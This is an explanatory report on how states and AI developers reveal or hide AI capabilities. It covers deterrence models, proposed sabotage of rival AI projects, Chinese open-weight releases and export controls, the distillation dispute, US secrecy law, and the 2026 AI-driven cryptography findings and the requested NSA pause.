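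In one paper's model, a small power may try to acquire advanced weapons and can then admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power decides whether to attack. It gains *a* from attacking but loses *c* if the small power is armed. If it leaves an armed small power alone, it loses *d*, because the weapons might reach terrorists. This loss is much larger if the small power's leader is what the paper calls "crazy", which inspectors can't determine.

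For example, let *a* be 4 and *c* be 10. Let *d* be 2 for a normal leader and 20 for a crazy one, and suppose that 10% of leaders are crazy, so that *d* averages 3.8. The big power attacks a country it knows is unarmed, because it gains 4. It leaves an armed one alone, because attacking would cost it 6 and waiting costs 3.8. If it doesn't know, and thinks there is a chance *m* that the country is armed, it attacks when

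4 − 10*m* > −3.8*m*

That holds when *m* is below about 65%. A country that leaves enough doubt can therefore deter the attack without having any weapons.

An armed country may hide its weapons if it expects that revealing them would provoke an attack. In the model, the big power attacks if it thinks that only a crazy leader would show off such weapons, because it would then lose 20 by waiting. When armed countries hide their weapons, unarmed ones are protected too, since refusing inspection no longer signals weakness. The unraveling argument, in which armed countries invite inspectors and every refusal therefore looks like weakness, can fail for this reason. The model also has an outcome in which everyone discloses, and expectations determine which outcome occurs.

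Ambiguity can even be good for the big power. If inspections were certain to reveal whether a country was armed, an unarmed country would expect an attack and have a strong reason to arm. When doubt protects it, it may not bother. But doubt also means the big power sometimes attacks an armed country that it would have left alone had it known the truth. Doubt can also fail to deter, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq and found no stockpiles.

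A state could deter an attack by hinting at a secret AI system, but only if the attacker fears that the system can already hurt it. An unfinished AI project might not be able to retaliate, so doubt about its progress could invite an attack instead.

### Can a state prove what its AI can do?

An AI system combines several capabilities, and Green and Long's conditions favor revealing some and hiding others. Knowledge of secret software flaws in an adversary's network resembles CANOPY WING, because the adversary could repair the flaws if it learned of them. An adversary has no comparable way to counter skill at designing weapons or planning supply lines, so the main risk of revealing that skill would be that others copy it.

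The ability to find new software flaws falls between these cases. A state could prove it by disclosing one flaw and keeping the rest. If its AI can quickly find more, the state loses little, which meets the condition about replacement. The danger is that others will then search for similar flaws. Any agency that had been saving such flaws for an attack probably lost some of them when disclosures surged after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

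A state that reveals an AI capability also has to convince others that it is real. Adversaries can photograph and count aircraft, although the appearance of military hardware can mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with weapons crowded onto their decks, looked stronger than better American ships that carried their missiles out of sight. Software has no appearance to judge, and observers of a demonstration can't tell whether people helped, how many attempts failed, or whether the state could run the system on a large scale during a war.

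The adversary could reduce these doubts by choosing the task itself, such as a new engineering problem to be solved within an hour. The short deadline would make it unlikely that human experts had produced the answer, and the answer would reveal little about how the model was trained. The same test would undermine a codebreaking capability, because an adversary that got its own secret message back decoded would be convinced and would quickly change its codes.

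A state can demonstrate AI for research or engineering fairly convincingly without showing a rival how to block it, although the rival may learn that the goal is achievable. A targeted cyberattack tool is much harder to advertise safely. Where private companies own the best models, their product launches may reveal a country's capabilities before its government has decided whether to reveal them.

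### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

So far the adversary's worst response has been to copy a capability or block it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a state would go further and sabotage a rival close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

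*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that states have both the motive and the means to stop each other from gaining the only superintelligence. A state that had it might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, and Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully. AI projects are vulnerable because data centers are hard to put underground, being so large and hot, most AI companies have weak security, and only a few suppliers make the essential hardware. An attacker could start with cyberattacks and escalate to physical ones if the rival continued.

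States most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors and a small lead might grow quickly. A state or developer therefore has a reason to hide its progress when that progress matters most. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if the United States expected sabotage and thought it would have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

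Hiding an AI project helps more when the project can gain a decisive lead quickly. If that takes three months of automated research and the owner can conceal the project for six weeks, a rival has about seven weeks left to react. If it takes only a month, the rival finds out too late. David Abecassis thinks that gaining such a lead might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

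They want states to be open, by allowing inspections, discussing what they would not tolerate and avoiding heavy defenses around AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better defenses made projects resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Critics dispute almost every step. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having an enemy destroy it, so the threat may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and push it toward less risky methods. Others object that a state can expand its AI research gradually, so there is no clear point at which an attack would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that ambiguous threats can deter, and give the example that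 no enemy has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. That is weak support, because the grid may have survived for other reasons.

Delaney divides the prediction into three parts, with China as the possible attacker. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts a 60% chance on it mounting attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down. The combined probability is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, but a country may take precautions against sabotage even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely.

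American developers have not behaved as if they feared foreign sabotage. Anthropic openly plans to use AI to build better AI, which is close to the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote similar public statements by Amodei and Altman. The companies may doubt the threat, expect the government to protect them, or see the danger as more distant than the money.

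### Preventive war on suspicion

When a state hides its progress, its rivals also become less sure that it hasn't made any. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study states that could make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power. If a rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment might go undetected, the state is tempted to make it and reveal it only once the balance has shifted. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

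Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would lose 100 if a secret AI project succeeded and 30 if it fought a war that was certain to stop the project. It attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the project exists. It starts with an estimate of 40%, and its spies find nothing. If the spies would have detected a real project 80% of the time, the estimate falls to 12% and the rival does not attack. If they would have detected one only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 35%, and the rival attacks a country that probably has no such project.

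The threshold for attacking is lower when an attack costs less. If the rival could stop the project with a cyberattack that cost it 5, even the 12% estimate would be enough to justify attacking. Better concealment therefore helps a state that is building a decisive system, but it also puts states that are not building one at greater risk of attack.

A state that is hiding nothing would want to prove it. Inspectors could check what its known data centers were running, but they would struggle to confirm that it had no others, or that its researchers had not found a much more efficient method. Delaney thinks a stable standoff depends crucially on solving this problem. Without trustworthy verification, each side would feel pressure to break out of the standoff first.

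## Why do Chinese developers publish so much, and what pushes them to stop?

Most Chinese AI developers let anyone download their models' weights, while the leading American developers keep theirs private. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released strong open-weight models, often with papers explaining how they built them. Publishing suits companies that are behind and that many foreign customers don't trust, but it suits them less as they catch up and need revenue. In 2026 the Chinese government also began to decide which AI technology should stay in the country.

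### Why openness suits a follower

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer cares about its distance from its best rival. A developer that publishes its model gains δ, because outsiders improve the model and a better reputation attracts recruits. The rival gains Δ from studying it. With two developers, publishing pays when

δ > Δ

Suppose the leader has made 100 units of progress and the follower 80. If the follower publishes its work and gains 6 units while the leader gains only 2, the gap shrinks from 20 to 16. If the leader published instead, it might gain 6 units and the follower 15, which would cut its lead from 20 to 11, so the leader doesn't publish. But if the follower reaches 98, and publishing would still give it 6 units but now give the leader 8, the gap would widen from 2 to 4, so the follower should stop publishing too.

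If this account is right, a developer's position in the race matters more than its nationality. Meta, an American company that trailed OpenAI, also gave away the weights of its Llama models. But the account leaves out revenue, governments and every rival except the best one. A Chinese startup also competes with other Chinese companies, which can download its model and sell access to it more cheaply.

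DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave similar reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. The explanation is flattering, but DeepSeek acted on it six months later by releasing R1.

Openness has also brought official favor. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and one with President Xi Jinping four weeks later. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing China's state-owned companies wants them to collaborate more on open-source AI.

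The two chairmen, both Republicans, conclude that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The researchers' description is good evidence that some people close to the government think this way, but it isn't an instruction to companies. A developer that is behind its competitors would have reason to publish even if the government had no such plan.

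### American companies that use Chinese models

A customer that downloads a model can run it on its own servers, so it doesn't have to send data to China. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks it would need six months to replace one of them.

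The chairmen's third example is Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees chose these companies to investigate, so these examples don't show what share of American businesses use Chinese AI. DoorDash also counted any model family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs, a low threshold. But the extent of use is hard to measure, because anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product.

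American policy may have made these models more attractive abroad. The Cairo Review argues that after the suspension of Claude Fable 5, foreign governments and companies may prefer Chinese open models because Washington can't interrupt access to them. Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Both companies can also keep their improvements private, so Alibaba may learn little from Airbnb's customized versions. The developer gains a reputation and perhaps future customers for its paid services, but it still has to pay to train the next model.

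### From open models to closed ones

The need for revenue has already led Alibaba to keep some of its best models closed. In January 2025 it released Qwen2.5-Max only as a service on its own cloud, and in September it did the same with Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters. It kept publishing the weights of smaller Qwen models, so customers could try those for free but had to pay Alibaba to use the large ones.

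ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has both open and closed models too. Its AI model Doubao is one of the most widely used in China, so the company has less need than a startup to attract users by giving a model away.

Some developers still release their models openly but have tightened the terms of use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The chairmen regard this as the second stage of a plan to make customers dependent and then charge them. But many software companies that have never had government help also give a product away and charge large users later. The committee also says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which would give them a reason to charge regardless of what Beijing wanted.

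Alibaba's two closed releases came before the government's 2026 talks about restricting models. Commercial motives explain them well enough, and there is no public evidence that officials ordered either one.

### What Chinese law restricts

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as military and diplomatic matters. People who handle classified information need approval to go abroad, and limits on their travel and employment continue for a time after they leave the job. But somebody with legal authority has to classify the information first, so an unpublished model isn't automatically a state secret. The authorities have not announced classifying any company's model, though they might not disclose it if they had.

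Export controls reach commercial AI more directly. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The public could comment until November 15, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

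One proposed restriction would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, exceeds the limit but is already public. Moonshot would need a license to publish a successor of the same size, though the ministry says it would grant one automatically. Because the limit is based on size, a smaller but more capable model could still fall below it.

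A ministry spokesperson explained in an interview how the rules would treat different ways of offering AI abroad (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

| What the company does | Treatment under the October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Has already published the technology | No control |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Automatic license, almost immediate |
| Sells access through an app, a website or its own servers | No control |
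| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | License, which can be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model for a customer abroad | License |
| Exports technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Ban |

These rules would barely slow an open release. They also give companies a small reason to prefer closed services, which would need no license. Their main effect on disclosure may be that companies must tell the government before a release. The ministries say they will adjust the list as technology develops, so they could later tighten the rules on open models without creating a new system.

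The proposal is strictest on military and security uses. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban the export of core technology from models trained on China's key sensitive data and from AI agents that serve national defense or core government work. It would also require a license for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

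One part of the notice took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, companies must register before they sell the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. They must state the recipient, the destination country and the expected price. A company can provide these details for a contract with a known customer, but it is unclear how it would do so for a model that anyone can download.

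### What officials have reportedly told companies

We know of other pressures toward secrecy only from press reports. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. By July 2026, China had expanded its travel curbs to top AI talent at private companies, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The same newspaper also published *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

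Travel limits prevent the informal conversations through which researchers learn what their rivals are working on, and they make it harder for foreign companies to recruit, though researchers can still publish. A researcher who values the freedom to travel may avoid joining a company whose work the government considers important, which would undo some of the recruiting benefit of openness.

In July, Reuters described a month of meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks said officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones. One said officials had considered making it an offense under national security law to leak or steal a company's AI technology. If so, officials may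 have thought existing law did not clearly protect that technology.

The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) said such limits would "upend the strategy" that had made Chinese AI companies global players. The October proposal was much milder, exempting existing open models and promising quick approval for new ones. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry says it listened to the main companies before drafting the proposal. The companies may have talked officials out of stricter rules, or officials may never have intended to adopt everything they discussed.

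Legal scholars are still discussing stricter controls. At a roundtable in May, they proposed three levels. An official journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal was not government policy. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced ones would need a security review. The most sensitive models could not be published, or could be used only in China.

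American AI is one reason for the government's caution. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos and feared Washington might use it against China. Anthropic's announcement in April may therefore have led China to consider hiding more of its own AI, and may also have encouraged rivals to build something similar.

### The distillation dispute

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, but distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal.

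Chinese researchers have openly described some of their distillation. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material.

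Papers like these could now be used as evidence for sanctions or in a lawsuit. A Chinese company can avoid providing such evidence by publishing a model's weights and saying less about its training data. Outsiders can't reliably work out from the weights where the data came from. For example, a model may call itself ChatGPT only because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote. DeepSeek made this argument in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's output, but that web pages in its training data contained some. Outsiders can't check this because DeepSeek has not published the data.

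American developers have the opposite problem, because they have to sell answers without giving away too much. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. A team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then uses it in training as often as it likes. This gives American developers another reason to keep hiding their models' raw reasoning traces. A developer that accuses a rival of distillation may also hesitate to publish its proof, since the details could show the rival how to avoid detection next time.

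At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to US officials as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official. Later that month the Ministry of Commerce said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA reports in *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

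The ministry went further the day after the September accusation. In Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), its spokesperson said that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that American companies' own technical reports showed them distilling Chinese models extensively. The spokesperson did not name any companies. China also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against its AI companies. Chinese papers plainly describe distilling American models, so the dispute is over how much distillation takes place, whether companies use deception to do it, and whether it breaks any law.

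The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the American view supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese view helps the companies' reputation.

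Z.ai's progress in hacking is modest evidence for the Chinese view. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so Z.ai would have had trouble copying it directly. But Z.ai could have learned from other strong American models then on general sale. To measure how much distillation helped, a developer would have to train the same model with and without American answers. Only the companies have the data to do this, and a company that found a large effect would be unlikely to publish it.

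### Does open publication show the Chinese frontier?

An open-weight model is unusually good evidence of what its developer can do. Anyone can test it, and the developer can't quietly replace it with a weaker version.

The developer still chooses what to publish. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the figure as the cost of the whole project. A rival that based its budget on that figure would badly underestimate the cost of developing such a model.

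Open-weight models trailed American ones by a measured four months or so on average in 2026, but this may overstate how far behind China is, because Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. Testers can correct for this by paying to use closed models that are on sale, but they can't do so for the unreleased models that officials and companies discussed in 2026. Those talks alone don't show that a much stronger Chinese model exists, because Reuters' sources did not name the models and every developer has some unfinished work.

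Distillation can make the opposite error more likely, because a model trained on an American model's answers may match that model on a test even though its developer could not have reached that level alone. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. If American developers stopped releasing their best models, Chinese companies that depended on distillation would slow down, but those with strong methods of their own would not. Outsiders can't tell from today's published models which companies depend on distillation.

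## Can a government order a private discovery kept secret?

The US government can forbid a patent applicant from revealing an invention, and it can restrict information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. But no US law gives it a general power to stop a company from revealing what its AI has found. When developers discovered weaknesses in encryption in 2026, the government seems to have relied on asking them to keep the findings secret.

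### How a patent secrecy order works

A secrecy order is a legal order forbidding an inventor to publish or disclose an invention. After the Second World War, the government lifted more than 6,500 wartime orders. By 1951 nearly 2,400 were in force again, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia article, and Congress made the power permanent that year. The law works as follows:

1. **Screening.** The Patent and Trademark Office checks new applications for subjects that might affect national security.
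2. **Agency review.** It shows the applications it flags to defense agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy.
3. **The order.** If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue an order. It withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
4. **Renewal.** An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. During a war or national emergency, orders can continue without yearly renewal.
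5. **Penalties.** An inventor who knowingly breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the patent rights too.
6. **Compensation.** Once the invention would otherwise have qualified for a patent, the owner can ask the agency to pay for the damage caused by the order and for any government use. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for more.

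Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that the patent office can keep examining an application under a secrecy order, and even find it allowable, but won't grant the patent. UpCounsel warns applicants that compensation is not automatic. An inventor can't avoid the system by applying abroad first, because anyone who makes an invention in the United States must get a license or wait six months before filing in another country.

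Most secrecy orders cover work that the government paid for. According to patent office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, 5,784 orders were in effect at the end of the 2017 fiscal year (FAS, 2017). The office issued 132 new orders that year and lifted 28, or about one in every 200 of those in force when the year began. Of the new orders, 39 were what officials call "John Doe" orders, which went to private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest.

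The total has since risen by about 13%. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives 6,543 in effect and 18 new John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. These numbers are less certain than the earlier ones, which came directly from the patent office. The office receives more than half a million applications a year, so if 18 is right, a private inventor's chance of getting an order is below one in 25,000. Nobody outside the government knows how many orders concern AI. FAS noted of the 2018 figures that the government had not released the criteria it was using.

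### What the act misses

The patent office can't issue an order without an application. If a company keeps a discovery as a trade secret, the office has nothing to screen, and the act does not require anyone to report a discovery to the government.

AI developers often have good reason not to apply for a patent. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, which would show rivals a training method the developer could have kept secret. Mathematical results are even less likely to appear in applications, because US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas or formulas alone. The office may therefore never see a new way to break a code, although it could matter far more to national security than most inventions in patent applications.

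The US government usually can't classify research that a developer pays for itself. Under the president's executive order on classified information, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. That can include research a developer does for the Pentagon.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information stays restricted until the government declassifies it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so a private researcher's idea can be secret from the moment of its creation, or "born secret", as lawyers call it.

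The Energy Department has used this power over private work very rarely. The one well-known case is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that the Australian company Silex Systems developed. In June 2001 the department announced that some privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. Silex had an American partner and needed US approval to develop its technology there, and the two governments had already signed an agreement on the process. The case shows that the government can restrict a private invention, but not how the law would work against a company that resisted.

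If an AI model worked out part of a nuclear weapon's design, the result would fit the definition even if no official was involved. The developer might not know it had produced a secret, since it can't compare the model's answer with classified documents. Anthropic has had the Energy Department's nuclear security agency test Claude's knowledge of the subject since 2024, which partly solves this problem. The act doesn't cover hacking, codebreaking or AI research itself.

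### The Davida case

The government tried to use secrecy orders on academic cryptography in the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish in a field that intelligence agencies had long dominated. In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had applied to patent. His university's chancellor objected publicly, the press covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. That year it also withdrew an order on a voice scrambler that private inventors in Seattle had designed.

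The NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and electronic eavesdropping, then looked for a way to work with researchers. In 1981 a panel that the American Council on Education had set up at the agency's request recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but researchers could refuse. Davida sat on the panel and dissented because he opposed even voluntary restraints of this kind.

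A secrecy order can do little once people know about the work, as a later case shows. In January 1987 the patent office imposed one on an identification scheme by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had already presented the research to other cryptographers, many of them outside the United States. The government soon withdrew the order.

### Free speech and prior restraint

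A prior restraint is a government order that stops people from publishing something, instead of punishing them afterwards. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

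The government has come closest to meeting that standard with nuclear weapons. In March 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though it was based only on unclassified sources. The judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act. In September the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the act's rules on private speech are constitutional.

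Courts have hardly considered whether patent secrecy orders violate the First Amendment. The government can argue that inventors accept the risk of such an order when they apply for a patent, but it couldn't make that argument about a developer that had never applied for one.

People can also give up some of their freedom to publish by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had broken a promise to submit his writing for review. A security clearance normally comes with a similar promise. Restrictions on what AI researchers publish would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge if the government first persuaded the researchers to accept clearances.

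### HAWK and the findings that stayed secret

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the key strength, so a scheme designed to take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break would take about 2<sup>64</sup>, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

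Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. Publication was also a strong advertisement for Anthropic, because outsiders could run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the key.

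The companies told the government about other findings in private. VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that these talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

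In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", The Information reported (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. These papers were separate from the findings the company was keeping secret.

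The public learned of the secret findings on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). The agency urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

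In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, along with their methods.

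The NSA's announcement makes the companies' claim more believable than an ordinary boast about an internal model, because the agency has the expertise to judge it. But the public doesn't know which systems are weak or by how much. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects many websites, banks and email services.

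### Who paused?

Accounts differ on whether the companies paused this work. The joint statement does not mention a pause. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for one but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On the same day, December 6, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. According to the Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google nearly stopped its research in November, and Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

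Two days later the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies.

These statements could all be true if the NSA asked for a pause in one narrow field and the companies complied to different degrees. The agency denied slowing technology, which is broader than denying that it asked for a pause. Reuters gives the most specific account, but it relies on two anonymous sources, only one of whom gave the October date for Anthropic. The November 30 papers don't disprove that date, since Anthropic could have finished the research earlier or agreed to pause only some of its work.

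Whether everyone stopped matters to the companies, because a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead in the field.

### Would a pause protect anyone?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should be careful how they disclose dangerous discoveries but should not slow the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people can trust a code only after many experts have tried to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

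Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their statement, which suggests they had doubts about a long pause. Altman sounded more content when he said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government had "correctly" decided it should control who sees such work and when.

The best argument for a pause is that spies can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to compare this danger with Goldwasser's concern. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an adversary can break it. Some information will become readable too early if

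*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for five years, replacing its encryption takes two, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in six. Records encrypted just before the replacement will be exposed for a year. They are at risk even if nobody can break the old encryption today, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to the NSA.

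An American pause makes *z* longer only if the adversary depends on stealing or copying American work. If Chinese researchers would find the same weakness on their own, the pause gains nothing and may delay the discovery that would have persuaded defenders to start replacing the code. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of the lead.

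Keeping a weakness secret for a limited time is easier to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI say they now plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Publishing the attack before then would help attackers more than defenders, but keeping it secret will matter less once most important systems have switched.

### Which legal tools fit AI?

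| Tool | What it can cover | Fit for a private AI discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | Poor, because a developer can choose not to apply |
| Ordinary classification | Information the government owns, commissions or controls | Good for government contracts, poor for a company's own research |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons, materials and energy | Good for nuclear information, irrelevant to codebreaking |
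| Export controls | Transfers to foreign countries and people | Partial, and open to a free-speech challenge if they block publication |
| Clearances and contracts | People and companies that agree to them | Good, as long as they agree |
| Informal request | Anything the company is willing to do | Fast and flexible, but hard to enforce or review |

An informal request can be hard to refuse when the government has other ways to hurt a company. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the cooperation. A company that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court and no right to the compensation that a patent applicant can seek.

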